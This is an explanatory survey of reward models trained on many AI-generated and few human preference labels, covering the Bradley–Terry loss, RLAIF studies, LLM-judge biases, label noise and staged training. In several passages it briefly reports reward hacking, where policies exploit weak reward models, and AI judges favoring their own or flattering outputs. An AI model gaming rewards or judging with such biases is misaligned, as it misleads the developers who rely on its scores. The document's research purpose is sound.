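# Reward models trained on many AI labels and a few human labels

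## What is a mixed-label reward model, and why would anyone build one?

A reward model gives a language model's response a numerical score. Developers train it to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. The reward model usually learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better one. In the earliest work, people supplied every label. A mixed-label reward model gets most of its labels from a cheaper source, usually another language model, and the rest from people.

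The scores stand in for what people value in an answer. Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no explicit function captures this, but that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons are also easier to collect than absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training.

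### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Most developers fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, which goes back to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It treats the probability that response A beats response B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

loss = −ln P(the response that the label favors beats the other one)

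Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives A a probability of 0.69 of being preferred. If the label favors A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If it favors B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the score difference to reduce the loss, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome opposite the label, which is 0.31 if the label favors A and 0.69 if it favors B. A label favoring B therefore moves the difference more than twice as far as one favoring A, whether or not the label is correct. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because the loss depends only on their difference.

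A label can also be a probability. If a labeler gives A a 60 percent chance of being better, the loss becomes a weighted average, 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 1.17 = 0.69, and training lowers the reward model's probability from 0.69 toward 0.60. This matters for AI labels because a language model can produce a probability for each pair without extra computation.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues lowered each score by a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Without a restraint like this, the policy can drift toward text that scores well but reads badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward models are also used more simply in best-of-N sampling,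 where a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same logistic loss directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. In place of the reward model's score, it uses how much more probable the policy makes a response than the starting model did. Both methods use the labels in the same way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical paper on what annotators' judgments are for, treats DPO as RLHF without the reward model and reinforcement learning steps, and applies nearly all of its analysis to both.

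### Human, AI and heuristic labels

A human label is a preference judgment by a person, who may use tools but decides the outcome. An AI label is the same judgment by a language model. A model that developers prompt or train for this job is called an LLM judge. A heuristic label is a preference that developers infer, without a human or AI judge, from an easily collected signal such as popularity or how the pair of responses was produced. For example, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists a benchmark, LitBench, whose labels come from upvote counts. Lambert describes prompting a model twice for a poem about a goldfish, once with the instruction that every sentence start with the letter g and once without it. Developers can then label the first poem as the preferred response to the full instruction without anyone having to read either poem.

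Human labels are slow to collect as well as expensive. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks of weekly batches, teams often discard much of the early ones, and the total bill can reach hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Preference data also works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a new version of the policy calls for new comparisons. On a summarization task, Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy whose labeling continued during training with one whose labels all came from the original model's outputs, and people preferred the first 71 percent of the time.

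An LLM judge can label a fresh batch whenever the policy changes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar ratio as a rule of thumb. The drawback is that an AI label is only a prediction of what a person would choose. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first response with the probability that the model does. A small set of human labels is the obvious way to measure how much a given gap between the two probabilities harms the policy.

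### What "human fraction" can mean

Claims that a reward model needs "only 10 percent human data" are hard to compare because authors calculate the percentage differently. In its plain sense, the human fraction is the share of training pairs that people labeled. Some authors instead mean the share of the labeling budget spent on human labels. Others start with an existing human dataset, discard most of it, and report the share they kept.

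The human share of a mixture can differ widely depending on how it is measured. If a team owns 100,000 human-labeled pairs, keeps 10,000 of them and adds 190,000 AI-labeled pairs, it has kept 10 percent of its human dataset, but people labeled 5 percent of the training pairs. If the team had to buy every label at the prices Lee and colleagues assumed, $0.67 per human label and $0.06 per AI label, the human labels would take 37 percent of the budget.

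Human labels can be a minority of the pairs but most of the cost. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) started from 155,577 pairs with human votes from Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. A Gemini model labeled the same pairs, and the paper then drew separate samples of 45,000 pairs with the human label and 110,000 with the AI label. Human labels made up 29 percent of this mixture, but at the prices above they would account for 82 percent of the cost. The Gemini model had picked the same winner as the human voter in only 68 percent of cases.

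Human input can take forms other than preference labels. In *EnGRICH* (2026), all 60,000 training pairs carry preference labels, and 12,000 of them, or 20 percent, also carry supervision derived from critiques by people. The 20 percent measures how much explanation people contributed, not how many of the preference labels came from them.

### From human-only labels to AI labels

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used only human labels. Their labelers chose the best of four continuations of a text, and the reward model learned from a four-way version of the loss above. For two style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough: people preferred the resulting policy to the untrained model 86 to 88 percent of the time, and four times as many labels barely improved the result. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers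 preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labelers had looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. A reward model trained only on human labels can therefore learn a shortcut too, which matters when it is the standard for judging a model trained on cheaper labels.

Three years later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) combined human and AI labels in one reward model in *Constitutional AI*. People judged which response was more helpful, and a language model judged which was less harmful. For each harmlessness pair, the researchers showed the model the conversation, the two responses and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and asked it to choose. They used the model's probabilities for the two options as a soft label. When they had the model reason step by step first,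 its answers became so confident that policies trained on the raw probabilities gave extreme responses, so they limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

The final set contained 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, so 43 percent were human. Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is flawed, because the older human harmlessness labels came from workers who tended to reward evasive answers, whereas workers in the final test were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Some of the AI labels' advantage may therefore reflect better instructions. The experiment also didn't test whether a few human labels can correct the errors in many AI labels, since neither subject had both kinds.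 Bai and colleagues chose not to mix the sources within a subject because they wanted to show that AI labels alone could train a model to be harmless.

Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared human and AI labels directly. They took existing datasets of human preferences for three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and used a large model, PaLM 2 L, to label the same pairs. They ran each pair through the model in both orders and averaged the results, because judges tend to favor one position. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, both starting from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS, and trained a policy against each. People then judged the policies' outputs.

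| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels | Before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting policy | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting policy | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, the two policies performed about equally well. The AI-label policy won 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on helpful dialogue. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting policy, and raters often favor length. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates over the starting policy on summaries fell to 59 and 61 percent but remained close to each other.

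The reward models differed more. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the one trained on human labels picked the response people preferred 79.3 percent of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2 percent. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0 and 67.8 percent. The eight-point gap in dialogue made no visible difference to the policy, which suggests that accuracy on held-out pairs only loosely predicts how useful a reward model is in training.

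The same study includes an early, disappointing test of a mixed-label reward model. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization on a human-labeled and an AI-labeled dataset together. A policy trained with it beat the starting policy 71 percent of the time, against 74 percent for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The human-labeled set was already large, so the test could show only whether adding AI labels helps when human labels are plentiful. The researchers named two set-ups they thought were more promising but did not try: training with AI feedback first and then refining with human feedback, and collecting far more AI labels than human ones. Much of the later work tries one or the other.

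### How developers combine the labels now

Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is not publicly known, and that many teams new to the field use no human data. Developers' published technical reports describe several different arrangements.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, trained the reward model for *Command A* (2025) in two stages, starting with the cheap labels. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabeled by an ensemble of existing reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs. Some of their labels reflect the strength of human preferences, and others come from model ensembles. Where an ensemble contradicted the human annotators, Cohere moved the pair back to the first stage. Even if people had labeled every pair in the second stage, human labels would make up only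 about 8 percent of the total. Cohere says it used two stages because its reward models memorized their data so readily that performance collapsed on a second pass.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used a much larger human share. Of its 82,000 pairs, about 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets with human annotation. NVIDIA generated the rest in a way that determined the labels in advance. A weaker model answered the real prompt, a stronger model answered a version changed to be slightly off topic, and the weaker model's answer was labeled the better one. This keeps the reward model from learning to favor whichever response sounds more capable. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy against this reward model raised its score on Arena-Hard, an automated test of chat quality, from 71.7 to 89.9, but lowered its score on IFEval, which checks whether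 a response obeys exact instructions, from 66.3 to 45.5. NVIDIA attributes part of that loss to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict obedience to constraints, and it reversed the drop in a later training stage that used automatic checks.

NVIDIA also uses rules to label safety data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) ranks a safe response to a harmful prompt above an unsafe one, and an ordinary answer to a harmless prompt above a needless refusal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines a synthetic safety set with HelpSteer3 and a selection of Arena votes. Its labels for general quality come from people and its safety labels come from rules, a split similar to the one Bai and colleagues used in 2022.

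Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning about a pair of responses before scoring it. NVIDIA moved to a larger one for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) because stronger policies had become better at exploiting weak reward models. Developers can give this model a written principle to judge by, so they can change the target between rounds of training without retraining the reward model. Even so, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports newly collected preference data in the training mix, along with a new version of the generative reward model.

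Other teams use human-verified labels to guide AI labeling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators verified labels with the help of external tools and strong language models, and those labels then guided language models in annotating a much larger pool. Its reward models are public, and others build on them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained its policy against one and commissioned no new annotation. It took prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but did not train on the accompanying human labels, so any human judgment that shaped the policy's rewards came indirectly, through Skywork's labels.

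People also contribute in ways other than labeling. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two kinds of reward model and adds responses by human experts as examples of style, because training on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose. At Anthropic, the short list of principles from 2022 has been replaced by *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as central to how the company trains its models.

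### What a small human set can do

A team with a few thousand human labels and a few hundred thousand AI labels still has to decide how to use the human ones. The simplest plan is to train on them last, as Cohere does with its better data. The reward model learns the broad pattern from the cheap AI labels, and training on the human labels then makes the final adjustments to its scores.

The team can also use the human labels earlier, to train or prompt the LLM judge. Each human label then influences every label the judge produces, which multiplies the label's effect, along with any mistake in it.

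If both kinds of label go into a single training run, the team has to set their relative weight. If every label counts equally, a hundred AI labels will outweigh one human label. The team can estimate how often the AI judge is right by comparing its labels with human labels on the same pairs, then reduce the weight of its labels accordingly.

The pairs labeled by both people and the AI judge can also show in which direction the judge errs. If the two disagree mostly when one response is much longer, lowering the weight of all AI labels leaves that bias in place. The team can estimate the average gap between human and AI labels on these pairs and use it to correct for the bias across the whole dataset.

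Finally, the team can send people the pairs where the judge is unsure or where several judges disagree. This saves labels on easy cases, but it interferes with the two previous uses. Pairs picked for their difficulty do not represent the rest, so the judge will look less accurate on them than it is overall. To also measure the judge's average error, the team has to set aside some human labels for a random sample, or record each pair's probability of being picked and reweight the results.

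## How do AI labels go wrong, and can more of them help?

Two LLM judges can agree with people equally often and still harm a reward model in very different ways. If one judge's mistakes are random, more labels will average them out, but if the other favors long answers, the reward model will learn that bias more firmly as labels are added.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability P. A judge shares their preferences, but a random error reverses each of its labels with probability e, whatever the pair contains. A label then favors A either because the preference was for A and no error occurred, or because it was for B and an error did:

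P(label favors A) = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

With P = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is above one half, so the reward model still learns to rank A above B. As long as e is below 0.5, random flips move every probability toward one half but never past it.

Flips shrink the score difference. In the Bradley–Terry formula, lowering a probability from 0.80 to 0.68 reduces the difference from 1.39 to 0.75. Smaller differences take more labels to detect. For a nearly even pair, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate, or 2.8 when e is 0.2. The extra labels are still worth buying if an AI label costs a tenth as much as a human one. A team that knows e can also correct the training loss for it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes for DPO, but no correction works at e = 0.5 because the labels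 then carry no information.

Suppose B is longer than A only because it repeats itself. People prefer A 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. The judge scores the two answers as people do, except that it adds one point to the longer one. The difference becomes −0.59, and the judge picks A only 36 percent of the time. The share of labels favoring A will probably fall between 26 and 45 percent in 100 labels on such pairs, and between 34.5 and 36.5 percent in 10,000. The extra labels make it more likely that the reward model will learn the wrong order. Because every response has a length, the reward model can also apply this bias to subjects where the judge made no mistakes.

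*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any gap between the judge's preference probabilities and people's. This includes the effect of random flips, which can turn 0.80 into 0.68. For ranking responses, the gap matters most when it pushes a probability across one half.

### What sways current judges

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two AI judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge compared the same pairs before and after a change that should not have affected its verdict. The researchers also sent every original prompt twice so they could subtract the verdicts that changed by chance.

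| Verdicts changed per 100, beyond chance | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Rewriting either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

Position bias, the best-known fault of LLM judges, has almost disappeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the newer judges penalize it, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so a judge may be right to discount them, and rewriting an answer to sound angry may also make it less clear.

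Other judges still favor length. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text. Length swayed them more than order did, and some strongly preferred longer answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with those of people. The models chose the more flattering version 75 to 85 percent of the time, and people about half the time. Biases may grow, vanish or reverse when a team changes its judge, so the team has to measure them again.

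Researchers dispute whether judges favor their own outputs. A judge may rate its own answers highly because they really are better, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used code tests that a computer can check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark failing code as passing when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Yet GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges on these tests, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so high accuracy did not rule out a strong bias. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 1.8, and neither model showed a clear effect on a benchmark of exact instructions. Among the open models tested in several formats, self-preference was worst in direct comparisons between two answers, the format that most AI labeling uses.

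Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their judges scored sets of story ingredients that each model had picked from a fixed list, so there was no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Telling a judge that a set was its own still raised the average score from about 4.5 to 4.9 out of 7, whichever model had made the set. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall self-preference when GPT-5.4 graded its own use of software tools. In AI labeling, the risk of self-preference is greatest when the judge compares a response from its own model family with one from another family.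 If both responses come from the same policy, favoring that policy's outputs gives neither much advantage.

Adding more judges does not necessarily cancel these errors, because judges tend to fail on the same pairs. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of these models and the 2026 LLM judges, with a correlation of 0.95. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in AI responses, a majority vote of eight untrained judges was less accurate than one small judge trained on human preferences. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

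The probabilities from the typed decision models also indicate which verdicts are fragile. For most of the changes tested, 30 percent of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3 percent of those given with a probability above 0.9. With some changes, including swapped order and invented citations, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Those shifts would still affect a reward model trained on soft labels.

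### How often judges and people agree

People disagree, so an AI judge can't be expected to match any one person every time. The usual point of comparison is a 2023 study of chatbot answers, cited in *MindTailor* (2026). Two people in that study agreed about 81 percent of the time when neither called a tie, and 63 percent when ties were included. Earlier projects measured 76 percent agreement on summaries and 73 percent on general instructions.

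Recent studies have compared newer AI judges with people on more demanding work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, had experts and a GPT-5 grader compare AI work with a professional's. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared human and AI assessments of suggestions for improving software interfaces. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators and an LLM judge decided whether a response broke a specific written rule. Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

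| Study | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, GPT-5.5 | kappa 0.59 | kappa 0.72 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |

In each case the judge came fairly close to the human level, and agreement depended heavily on the task. A clear rule produced high agreement among both people and judges. Agreement can be much lower on open preferences. The Gemini model that relabeled Arena's pairs matched the public's votes only 68 percent of the time. Newer judges can do better on the same task. In the interface study, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of only 0.48.

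Comparing LLM-human agreement with agreement between humans can make an LLM judge look better than it is if the LLM is scored against an average of human ratings. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts reached a kappa of 0.40 with each other on one scale, while two LLM judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' mean. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so the mean is easier to agree with, and the higher kappas don't show that the LLMs are better judges than the experts.

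### Noise and bias in human labels

Human labels can also be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. The workers failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. Their actual choices matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used human preference dataset from Anthropic, only 56 percent of the time.

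Experts may disagree even more on contested subjects. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had mental health experts rate AI responses and found almost no consistency in their ratings of how well a response kept appropriate boundaries (an intraclass correlation of 0.087, where 1 would be perfect). The study concludes that a label on this question is more likely to reflect the expert's own framework than the quality of the response.

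People have systematic biases too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a model told to prefer longer answers matches about 57 percent of the human labels in two public datasets. In another human-labeled dataset, analyzed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. On the French government's public comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), voters may favor confident, conversational or emoji-filled answers, and some may not read both responses carefully.

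Training a reward model can amplify even a slight human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind several popular reward models. When only one response used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. The reward models trained on this data favored jargon far more than people did, and in controlled tests their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs.

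### What reward models tolerate

To find out how much label error a reward model can tolerate, researchers reverse a known share of the training labels and test the model on clean ones. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four public datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance hardly suffers until 30 to 40 percent of the labels are wrong. With 30 percent flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness because guessing already gives 50 percent accuracy. For example, a model that starts at 70 percent accuracy and keeps 79 percent of it is right only about 55 percent of the time. The models' predicted probabilities also moved toward one half, as the formula for random flips implies.

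Wu repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF with two small reward models and measured both accuracy and score differences. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Its average score difference halved when about 16 percent of labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at about 33 percent. The formula predicts halving at 25 percent for nearly even pairs and somewhat earlier for clearer ones. Accuracy counts only which response scores higher, so it can stay high while the score differences shrink.

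That loss affects best-of-N sampling, which Wu tested with up to 64 responses per prompt. With half the labels flipped, the selected responses were no better than random picks, but the corrupted reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of responses grew. Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on unflipped labels, so the test measures lost signal, not what people would think of the responses.

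Other experiments broadly agree:

- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which is milder than flipping, since a random label is often right by luck. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 80 percent with a quarter of the labels randomized, 76 percent with half and 53 percent with all of them.
- In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance when half its labels were flipped, exactly as the formula predicts.
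- *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that ordinary DPO lost accuracy quickly as flips increased, so a policy trained directly on the labels may have less tolerance than a separate reward model.

More data helps against this kind of noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which left 33.6 percent of them different from the noiseless labels. Results improved with more comparisons along the same trend as without noise, though the trend seemed to need more comparisons to become clear. But extra labels cannot make up for misleading pairs. Shen and colleagues found that enlarging a real dataset often did not improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. In one case, 10,000 pairs from one dataset beat 140,000 from another.

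The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. Wu reversed the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest winners and, separately, on the 30 percent with the closest contests. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, but reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. The noise in the scaling study also fell mostly on close pairs, but each label there was still more likely to be right than wrong. Wu reversed every label in the group, so the reward model learned the opposite of the right order. Real judges err most on close pairs, where random errors only slow learning. If a bias decides most of those pairs, the result will be closer to Wu's.

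Random label noise can strengthen a bias. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them flipped. One likely reason is that noise hides subtle signs of quality more than it hides length, which is easy to measure.

### What a small human audit can detect

Held-out AI labels share the judge's bias, so a team needs human labels to find it. Suppose the team picks 400 AI-labeled pairs at random, has people label them without seeing the judge's answers, and finds that the people agree with the judge on 300, or 75 percent. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or 2.2 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 71 to 79 percent, so the true agreement rate probably lies in that range. The audit costs $268 at the $0.67 per human label that Lee and colleagues assumed.

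The same audit measures agreement much less precisely for any one type of pair. If only 40 of the 400 pairs involve medical advice, and agreement there is also 75 percent, the interval is ±13 points. The judge could be nearly as good as people on medical questions or not much better than chance. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 290 medical pairs.

When checking for a suspected bias, the direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. In each of the 100 pairs where the judge and the people disagreed, one chose the longer response and the other the shorter. If the judge favored longer responses no more than people do, it would have chosen the longer one about 50 times, give or take 10. If it chose the longer one 65 times, that would be strong evidence of a length bias, even though overall agreement is still 75 percent. The medical pairs would include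 only about ten disagreements, so the split would have to be at least nine to one to be convincing.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software code, includes a check of this kind. Its LLM and human panels agreed on 88 percent of comparisons between systems, but the gap between their scores still correlated with answer length (0.18). This correlation is weak and accounts for about 3 percent of the variation, but a policy in training could exploit it on every response.

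A judge that agrees with a human annotator on 75 percent of pairs may be wrong on fewer than a quarter of them, because the annotator makes mistakes too. If each is right 85 percent of the time and they err independently, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75 percent, of pairs. Having a second person label some of the audit pairs shows how much of the disagreement comes from the annotators. A bias that the judge and the annotators share is harder to find, because it makes them agree. If both favor confident answers regardless of accuracy, the audit will count the resulting errors as correct labels, and only a more careful check of the answers themselves will expose them.

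## Does it work to train on cheap labels first and human labels last?

The simplest way to use a small set of human labels is to train on it last, after the pairs with cheap labels. Published results show that the first stage helps, most of all when the second set is small. The evidence that a short final stage on human labels removes the biases learned in the first stage is much weaker.

### The sequence step by step

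Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. The developer then replaces the layer that predicts words with a scoring head, a single linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the response into one number. Next, the developer trains the whole model, including the head, on the AI-labeled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and finally on the human-labeled pairs with the same loss.

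When training on the human labels, the developer has to choose a learning rate, which controls how much each batch of labels changes the model, and decide when to stop. The developer can keep the scoring head from the first stage or restart it from random values. The developer can also mix in some of the AI-labeled pairs so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them.

### Where the recipe comes from

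Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the middle stage and called it preference model pretraining. They built their pairs from three websites:

- Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question. The answer with more upvotes counted as better, with a bonus if the person who asked had accepted it.
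- Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments, also ranked by votes.
- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs from edits that reversed suspected vandalism, with the restored text as the better one.

All of these are heuristic labels. People cast the votes and made the edits, but nobody asked them to compare the two texts.

The researchers then fine-tuned on human comparisons of summaries, a common-sense test and five sets of moral judgments. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly raised accuracy in models above about 1 billion parameters and had no effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less.

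A model pretrained on the preference loss alone did better at first than a model that had skipped this stage, but later fell behind it. The gain became consistent when the researchers added a language-modeling loss, which trains the model to reproduce the better text in each pair. Language modeling alone made almost no difference. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss alone teaches shallow cues such as length, and that predicting the text forces the model to learn more about its content.

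Converting the ranked pairs into binary comparisons also improved transfer, raising accuracy by about 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers turned each pair in which A beats B into two comparisons, one in which A marked "good" beats A marked "bad" and one in which B marked "bad" beats B marked "good".

Their explanation is that a ranking learned on one website may not suit the next task, so the model has to unlearn it. They tested this with 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. They pretrained models on scrambled versions of the order and fine-tuned them on the correct one. The more scrambled the first order was, the more slowly the models learned, and past a certain point they did worse than a model with no pretraining. Pretraining on a simple division of the symbols into a good half and a bad half gave results between the extremes. Training first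 on an AI judge's labels could therefore do harm if the judge ranks responses very differently from people. The harm may be smaller with real text, because its features, unlike those of arbitrary symbols, carry over from one example to the next.

In another variant, the researchers replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model and always labeled the human comment as better. This improved transfer to the common-sense test and, to a lesser extent, to summaries, but results on moral judgments were mixed. The common-sense and summary tests contain model-written text, so cheap pairs should probably resemble the responses the reward model will later score.

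*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the same three stages for Anthropic's early assistant, with people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness in the last stage. The work preceded *Constitutional AI*, so it used no AI labels.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, ran the largest test of the recipe in *WorldPM*. They first compared 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question site Quora. Stack Exchange gave the best reward model, and its mathematics board alone did about as well as the whole network. They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once.

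Before any fine-tuning, models of every size improved steadily with more data on pairs where one answer had a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a drift off topic. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout as data increased, the 7-billion one improved on some tests, and the smallest didn't generalize at all.

More forum data did not help on subjective tests, which used votes from Arena, expert ratings from HelpSteer2 and GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness. The loss on these sets soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. Style may be one cause, because the model relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while Arena voters and GPT-4 still favored them. Correcting for style put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on most of these sets, but more data still did not improve the results.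 Wang and colleagues do not explain the rest, but they suspect that forum preferences conflict with the raters' in other ways. This is a serious limit, because developers can often check mathematics and code automatically and need a reward model most where quality is a matter of judgment.

The researchers then fine-tuned the forum-trained models on three public datasets and compared them with models that had only been fine-tuned. The gains below are averages of their style-corrected results within each type of test.

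| Gain from the forum stage, in points of accuracy | 7B, 7K pairs | 7B, 100K pairs | 7B, 800K pairs | 72B, 7K pairs | 72B, 100K pairs | 72B, 800K pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (3 tests) | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Checkable answers (8 tests) | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Planted flaws (3 tests) | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Safety (4 tests) | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
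| All 18 tests | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

The average gains were largest with 7,000 fine-tuning pairs. For the 72-billion-parameter model, they had almost disappeared at 800,000 pairs. Gains differed widely between tests. For example, with 7,000 pairs, the larger model's accuracy on one set of coding problems rose from 60.8 to 69.3 percent.

The columns differ in label source as well as size. Wang and colleagues describe all three as human preference datasets, but language models labeled the middle one, UltraFeedback, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists it under AI preferences. HelpSteer2, the 7,000-pair set, is the one Wang and colleagues credit to trained human annotators, so it is the clearest case of human labels coming last. It also has the largest gains.

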